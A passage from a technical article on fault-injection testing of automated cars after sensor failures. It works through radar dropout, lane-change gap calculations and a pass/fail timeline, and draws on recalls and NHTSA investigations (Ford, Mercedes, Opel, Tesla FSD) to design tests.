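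The driver may also be unavailable before the fault. The regulation requires the car to monitor signs such as blinking or conscious head movement, but the car may go up to 30 s without detecting them before it must warn the driver. It then has another 15 s before it must issue a transition demand, so a driver could have been asleep for 45 s when the radar fails. A test in which the driver falls asleep 30 s before the fault is harder than the usual one, in which an alert test driver ignores the warning.

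### Stopping without a driver

A driverless car that loses its forward radar must still track the car ahead with its other sensors, stay in its lane, watch the traffic behind and find somewhere to stop. Its computer, steering, brakes and power supply must all work until it stops. A test that checks only the forward view would miss a wiring fault that disables the rear radars as well as the forward one.

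Changing lane shows how much the other sensors have to do. Regulation 157 applies to Level 3, but its limits are a useful yardstick. For a move towards the hard shoulder or a slower lane, the automated car should not make an approaching car brake harder than 3.7 m/s², and the gap should never be less than the automated car travels in 0.5 s. If the approaching driver begins to brake 0.4 s after the lane change starts, the distance needed behind the automated car is

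0.4*c* + *c*² / (2 × 3.7) + 0.5*v*

where *v* is the automated car's speed and *c* is the closing speed. For another car approaching at 36 m/s (130 km/h), this gives:

| Speed of the automated car | Free distance needed behind it |
|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 22 m |
| 20 m/s | 51 m |
| 10 m/s | 107 m |

The more the car slows before changing lanes, the farther back it must be able to detect approaching traffic. Braking too early can also make it stop in its lane. A car braking from 30 m/s at 4 m/s² stops after 7.5 s, so if it waits 3 s before the lane change, it has 4.5 s left. Moving 3.5 m sideways within the limit of 1 m/s² takes at least 3.7 s. If the indicator also flashes for 3 s before the car moves over, only 1.5 s remain, and the car stops before it has left its lane. It therefore has to brake more gently at first.

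Testers also need to check where the car chooses to stop. They can put a broken-down car on the hard shoulder, end the shoulder at a bridge, or have a motorcycle approach from behind. In each case the best response may be to drive on slowly to the next safe place, which the car can do only if it has enough sensor range left.

Stopping in a live lane is the last resort. A driver who approaches at 30 m/s, takes 2 s to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 135 m to stop. If a bend hides the stationary car until it is 100 m away, that driver hits it at 74 km/h. The risk lasts as long as the car stays there, so the test should also cover the hazard lights, the call for help and the time until somebody can move the car.

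Developers describe designs that could meet these demands, though these are not test results. Waymo's *Safety Report* (2021) describes a second computer that runs all the time and can bring the vehicle to a safe stop if the main one fails, along with backup steering, braking and power. The vehicle's response depends on the road, the traffic and how serious the fault is. Mercedes-Benz says its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, has redundant brakes, steering and power supply, and sensors that work on different physical principles so that they can partly replace one another.

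Neither description gives the time it takes to detect a silent radar or the smallest gap during the stop. A joint paper by car makers and suppliers, published by BMW Group, collects methods for designing and testing Level 3 and 4 systems, with the aim of providing evidence that automated driving is, on balance, less risky than average human driving. That aim is sensible for the whole system, but a car could meet it and still handle a rare sensor fault badly, because such faults hardly affect the average.

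### A pass and a fail

In the final version of the motorway test, the Level 3 car drives at 30 m/s in the lane next to the hard shoulder, 60 m behind the lead car. Its radar stops sending data, and its driver never responds. After 3 s, the lead car brakes at 6 m/s² from 30 to 20 m/s and then holds that speed. With the camera alone, the car needs 1.5 s to respond.

| Time | Car that passes | Car that fails |
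|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Radar goes silent | Radar goes silent |
| 0.15 s | Software detects the fault | Software detects the fault |
| 0.25 s | Transition demand starts | Transition demand starts |
| 0.55 s | Starts slowing to 27 m/s, follows the lead car by camera | Holds 30 m/s; the software still needs two sensors to confirm an object |
| 2.2 s | Keeps tracking the lead car | Deletes the lead car's track |
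| 3.0 s | Lead car brakes | Lead car brakes |
| 4.0 s | Seat or wheel vibrates to alert the driver | Seat or wheel vibrates to alert the driver |
| 4.5 s | Brakes at 4 m/s² | Does not react |
| 6.3 s | Follows at 20 m/s, 55 m behind | Still at 30 m/s, 35 m behind |
| 9.8 s | Still following | Hits the lead car, 36 km/h faster |
| 10.3 s | Starts the minimum risk manoeuvre, slows gently | – |
| 13.3 s | Indicates at 17 m/s | – |
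| 16.3 s | Starts moving onto the hard shoulder | – |
| 20.3 s | Is on the hard shoulder, brakes at 4 m/s² | – |
| 24.6 s | Stands still with its hazard lights on | – |

The failing car detects the fault as quickly as the other car and issues every warning on time, so a test that ended when the vibration started would pass both. The minimum risk manoeuvre could not have prevented the collision, which occurs almost half a second before the earliest time the manoeuvre may start.

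The passing car drives about 460 m without its radar. Its early slowdown matters most in a harder version of the test, in which the lead car brakes to a standstill. The passing car stops 6 m behind the lead car. If it had held 30 m/s until the lead car braked, it would have hit the lead car at 48 km/h.

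## Comparing the tests with sensor failures on the road

Engineers can inject only the faults they have thought of. Recall filings and crash investigations describe faults that occurred in cars sold to the public, so engineers can use them to find faults missing from their tests. Most of these cars have only driver assistance, but cars with more automation use similar radars and cameras.

### A radar misaligned at the factory

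Between April and November 2023, Ford built 209 Escapes with a misaligned forward radar because the board used to align the radars at the factory was in the wrong position. According to Ford's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V-440* (2024), the adaptive cruise control could brake unexpectedly for an overhead object that was not in the car's path. The same misalignment could also weaken or disable emergency braking, which needs both the radar and the camera to confirm an obstacle.

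Ford entered "None" under "any warning that can occur". It found the problem in its own factory, where an unusually high number of cars were failing the alignment check. Engineers compared the recorded alignment angles with the error the board's wrong height would produce, and concluded that other cars had passed the check when they should have failed. A likely reason is that the check used the same misplaced board as its reference.

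By June 2024, Ford knew of no complaints, accidents or injuries. The absence of reports from 209 cars is compatible with a reported incident rate of up to 1.4% of cars. Drivers may also not report a car that slows briefly under a bridge.

The remedy is a software calibration. According to Ford's instructions to dealers, *New Vehicle Demonstration / Delivery Hold* (2024), a technician starts the procedure and then drives past many visible objects at 56 km/h or more for up to 20 minutes. The message "Front Sensor Not Aligned" stays on while the procedure runs. The car could therefore display a suitable warning, but its software presumably registered the factory calibration as correct. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V440* (2026) shows that 184 of the 209 cars had been recalibrated by April 2026, almost two years after the recall.

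In the earlier fault list, a collision or an ageing bracket turns a correctly aligned radar out of position. The Escapes had the error from their first drive, so a check for a sudden jump or a slow drift would have missed it.

Misaligned radar can also make a vehicle brake too late, which a tester who looked only for unnecessary braking would miss. Ford (2021) recalled vehicles whose misaligned radar could make them follow too closely under cruise control and brake late in an emergency. The entry *Ford Motor Company*, on a website that copies US recall data, lists 839 Rangers and Broncos.

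### Lost sensors and missing warnings

A recall of 12 Mercedes-AMG G 63 and G 580 cars in October 2025 involved a fault closer to the silent radar in the motorway example. *Loss of automatic emergency braking*, another copy of the US data, reports that the circuit board of the front short-range radar may fail, and that the car then loses emergency braking, cruise control and lane keeping. *Recall 25V711000* records that dealers replace the sensor. Lane keeping usually depends mainly on a camera, so its loss suggests that the software switches off a whole group of functions when one sensor fails, which a Level 3 car could not do.

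NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V165*, on a 2026 recall of Ford and Lincoln vehicles, describes a camera-processing module that can overload when it tracks many moving objects in dense traffic. The module then resets, and the car briefly loses functions such as pre-collision assist. If the module resets several times over several starts of the car, the loss can become persistent. The driver may see warnings such as "Front Camera Fault" and "Pre-Collision Assist Not Available". Ford (2026) tells dealers to update the module's software.

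An ordinary test could miss this fault, because a fast desktop computer might never overload and a bench that clears the fault memory between runs would never reproduce the persistent loss. The fault also tends to occur in dense traffic, where a dropout is more dangerous. If 10% of moments in dense traffic are dangerous, compared with 1% of all moments, a dropout that occurs only in dense traffic is ten times as likely to come at a dangerous moment as one that occurs at random.

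In other cars the warning itself fails. More than 17,000 Opel Astras in Germany need a software update because the warning lamp for failed emergency braking stays off when the front camera is dirty or blocked. *Fehlende Warnanzeige*, a report in the German trade magazine Autohaus, adds that related Peugeot, Citroën and DS models have the same problem. A log that records only the software's decision to warn could show no fault in such a car, so the tester has to film the lamp. Euro NCAP's covered-sensor test would probably have revealed the problem.

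Autohaus' *Fehlerhafte Assistenzsysteme*, citing the federal motor transport authority, reports that almost 4,000 Ford Kugas were recalled in Germany in October 2026 because several assistance systems can be switched off without the driver noticing. A software update should fix this. The recall is a reason to test warnings, but it is weak evidence about sensors, because software can switch off assistance while every sensor is working.

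### Tesla's cameras in fog and glare

The largest current investigation concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver assistance system that relies only on cameras. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and added software meant to detect when the cameras' view has degraded. NHTSA is investigating whether that software fails to detect glare, fog or airborne dust, or warns the driver too late.

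NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, Tesla's FSD did not detect the poor visibility, or gave no alert until just before impact. In some, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since updated the detection software, and according to its own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine.

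NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage, on 18 March 2026. It now covers 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*. On 2 July the agency sent Tesla further questions, with answers due by 12 August. It still described the defect as alleged and asked whether Tesla planned a recall for any of its software changes.

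The questions in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) would also suit a fault-injection test. For each kind of poor visibility, the agency asks how long the system takes

- to recognise the condition after it first comes into view
- to decide whether to stay engaged
- to alert the driver
- to disengage after the alert.

It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A tester who timed only when the alert started would miss that change, although it could affect how quickly a driver reacts.

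A camera facing the sun is still intact, so these crashes involve a performance limit and the system's failure to detect it. They do not show how well sensor fusion handles such a limit, because FSD had no other type of sensor to use. They also do not show that radar would have prevented the crashes, since the software might have ignored it, as openpilot did in some of Zhong and colleagues' simulations.

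### Healthy sensors, wrong decisions

Public records of driverless fleets contain little about sensor faults. California's 2021 reports, for example, include only one "sensor failure". Complaints about these fleets often describe what the vehicle did without identifying the cause.

In October 2026, for example, NHTSA began to assess a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, a fleet of about 1,000 vehicles, were speeding. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes. The petitioner does not allege a sensor fault. A dirty camera or a software error could make a car miss a speed limit sign, but a car could also read the sign correctly and choose the wrong speed.

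More sensors do not necessarily solve such problems. Weißenberg (2026) writes in *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion* that neither Tesla's camera-only cars nor the multi-sensor vehicles of Waymo and most other manufacturers reliably recognise unusual scenarios. These scenarios belong in the tests with healthy sensors. Engineers with access to the recorded sensor data can replay an incident with the faulty readings corrected. If the software still makes the same mistake, the sensor was not the only cause.

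### What the records leave out

A fault that a car tolerates does not lead to a recall report. Suppose 1,000 radars fail, the cars cope in 990 cases, and drivers report five of the ten incidents that follow. An investigator would see five failures and no successes, although the cars tolerated 99% of the faults. For the same reason, recalls cannot be used to estimate how likely each fault is when ranking faults. The 209 Escapes, for example, are the cars Ford built with a misplaced board at one factory over seven months, so that number does not show how common the fault is in other cars.

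Reporting is also uneven. Ford could identify its cars because the factory had stored their alignment angles. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. A manufacturer that records more will find more faults, so a long list of recalls can reflect careful monitoring.

The stated cause usually comes from the manufacturer, which files the recall report once it has determined that a defect exists (NHTSA, *2025 annual recalls report*, 2026). Ford's explanation for the Escape is credible because its engineers could calculate the angle that the board's wrong height would produce and compare it with the stored data. Outsiders can seldom make such a comparison. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much the public can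 learn from redacted federal crash records. Even an unredacted entry showing that a system was engaged would not show that a sensor had failed.

Finally, a crash on the road has no matching run with properly working sensors to compare it with. If a car hits another in low sun, nobody can repeat the same drive under cloud. A tester can reconstruct the crash in a simulator and run it with and without the glare, but the result depends on how realistic the simulated glare is.

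These limits matter more for estimating risk than for deciding what to test, because one documented case is enough to show that a fault can occur. Each stage given below is a judgement about the earliest at which a tester could credibly reproduce the case.

| Case | Addition to the test list | Earliest credible stage |
|---|---|---|
| Ford Escape radar | Vertical error from the first drive, with an overhead sign | Software |
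| Mercedes short-range radar | Sensor failure, recording which functions stop and which continue | Hardware |
| Ford camera module | Dense traffic over several starts, without clearing the fault memory | Hardware |
| Opel Astra warning lamp | Covered camera, with a second camera filming the lamp | Vehicle |
| Tesla FSD | Fog and glare that build up during the run, timed until the driver reacts | Software for detection; vehicle for the driver |

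### Turning the Escape recall into a test

Ford's filing does not give the size of the angular error, so a tester has to find out which angles are dangerous. Suppose the lower edge of a motorway sign is 5.5 m above the road, and the radar's software places every object too low by an angle *ε*. At a distance *R*, the sign seems to be at a height of about

5.5 m − *R* tan *ε*

Assume the software treats anything below 2 m as being in the car's path. The sign then looks like an obstacle at distances greater than 3.5 m / tan *ε*, and seems to rise out of the way as the car approaches. At 30 m/s, the example car responds to a stationary obstacle at 129 m, and its brakes take effect 0.55 s later, at 112.5 m. If it brakes at 4 m/s² until the sign seems high enough, the result is:

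| Vertical error | Sign looks like an obstacle beyond | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1° | 201 m | None |
| 1.5° | 134 m | None |
| 2° | 100 m | 1.7 m/s |
| 3° | 67 m | 6.9 m/s |

An error of 3° is dangerous because a driver following 10 m behind, who takes 2 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², would hit the car. The earlier test oracle would still pass the faulty run, because it counts braking as unnecessary only above 5 m/s². The recall therefore shows that both the pass criterion and the list of faults were incomplete. Comparing the faulty run with the healthy run fixes the pass criterion, since the healthy car does not slow down at all.

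The same error could also explain the weaker emergency braking. At 2°, a real car 40 m ahead seems 1.4 m lower than it is, which puts much of it below the road surface. If the software discards the radar's reading as implausible, nothing confirms the camera's detection and the system does not brake.

| Part of the test | Content |
|---|---|
| Fault | Wrong vertical angle in the radar's stored calibration, present before the car starts and permanent |
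| Size | −3° to 3° in steps of 0.25°; the run at 0° is the healthy comparison |
| Overhead run | 30 m/s with cruise control on, empty lane, sign 5.5 m above the road |
| Obstacle run | 50 km/h with cruise control off, stationary car ahead |
| Detection run | 20 minutes at more than 56 km/h on a road with barriers and posts |
| Limit for the overhead run | Never more than 1 m/s slower than the healthy car |
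| Limit for the obstacle run | Emergency braking starts no more than 0.1 s later than in the healthy car |
| Limit for the detection run | Warning shown and affected functions off by the end |

An angle passes if the car meets the limits in both the overhead and obstacle runs. If it misses either, it must meet the limit in the detection run. The 20 minutes come from the dealers' procedure, which shows that the radar can determine its own alignment in that time. That delay may be tolerable for driver assistance, but a Level 3 car should not offer automated driving until it has confirmed the alignment, because its driver may not be watching when the car brakes for a sign.

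The software stage could have revealed the danger if the test had run the radar's own code and the simulated road had included overhead signs. A test that changed only an object list without heights could not represent the fault. The 50 overhead and obstacle runs take 20 s each, or about 17 minutes in total, and the 25 detection runs take a little over eight hours in total. A few drives under a real sign with a deliberately miscalibrated radar would then confirm the result.

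These tests would have shown the factory how much vertical error the car tolerates, but they could not have revealed the misplaced board. To find it, the factory needed a second measurement that did not depend on the board. For instance, it could have run the 20-minute road procedure on one car from each batch and compared the resulting angle with the one measured using the board.
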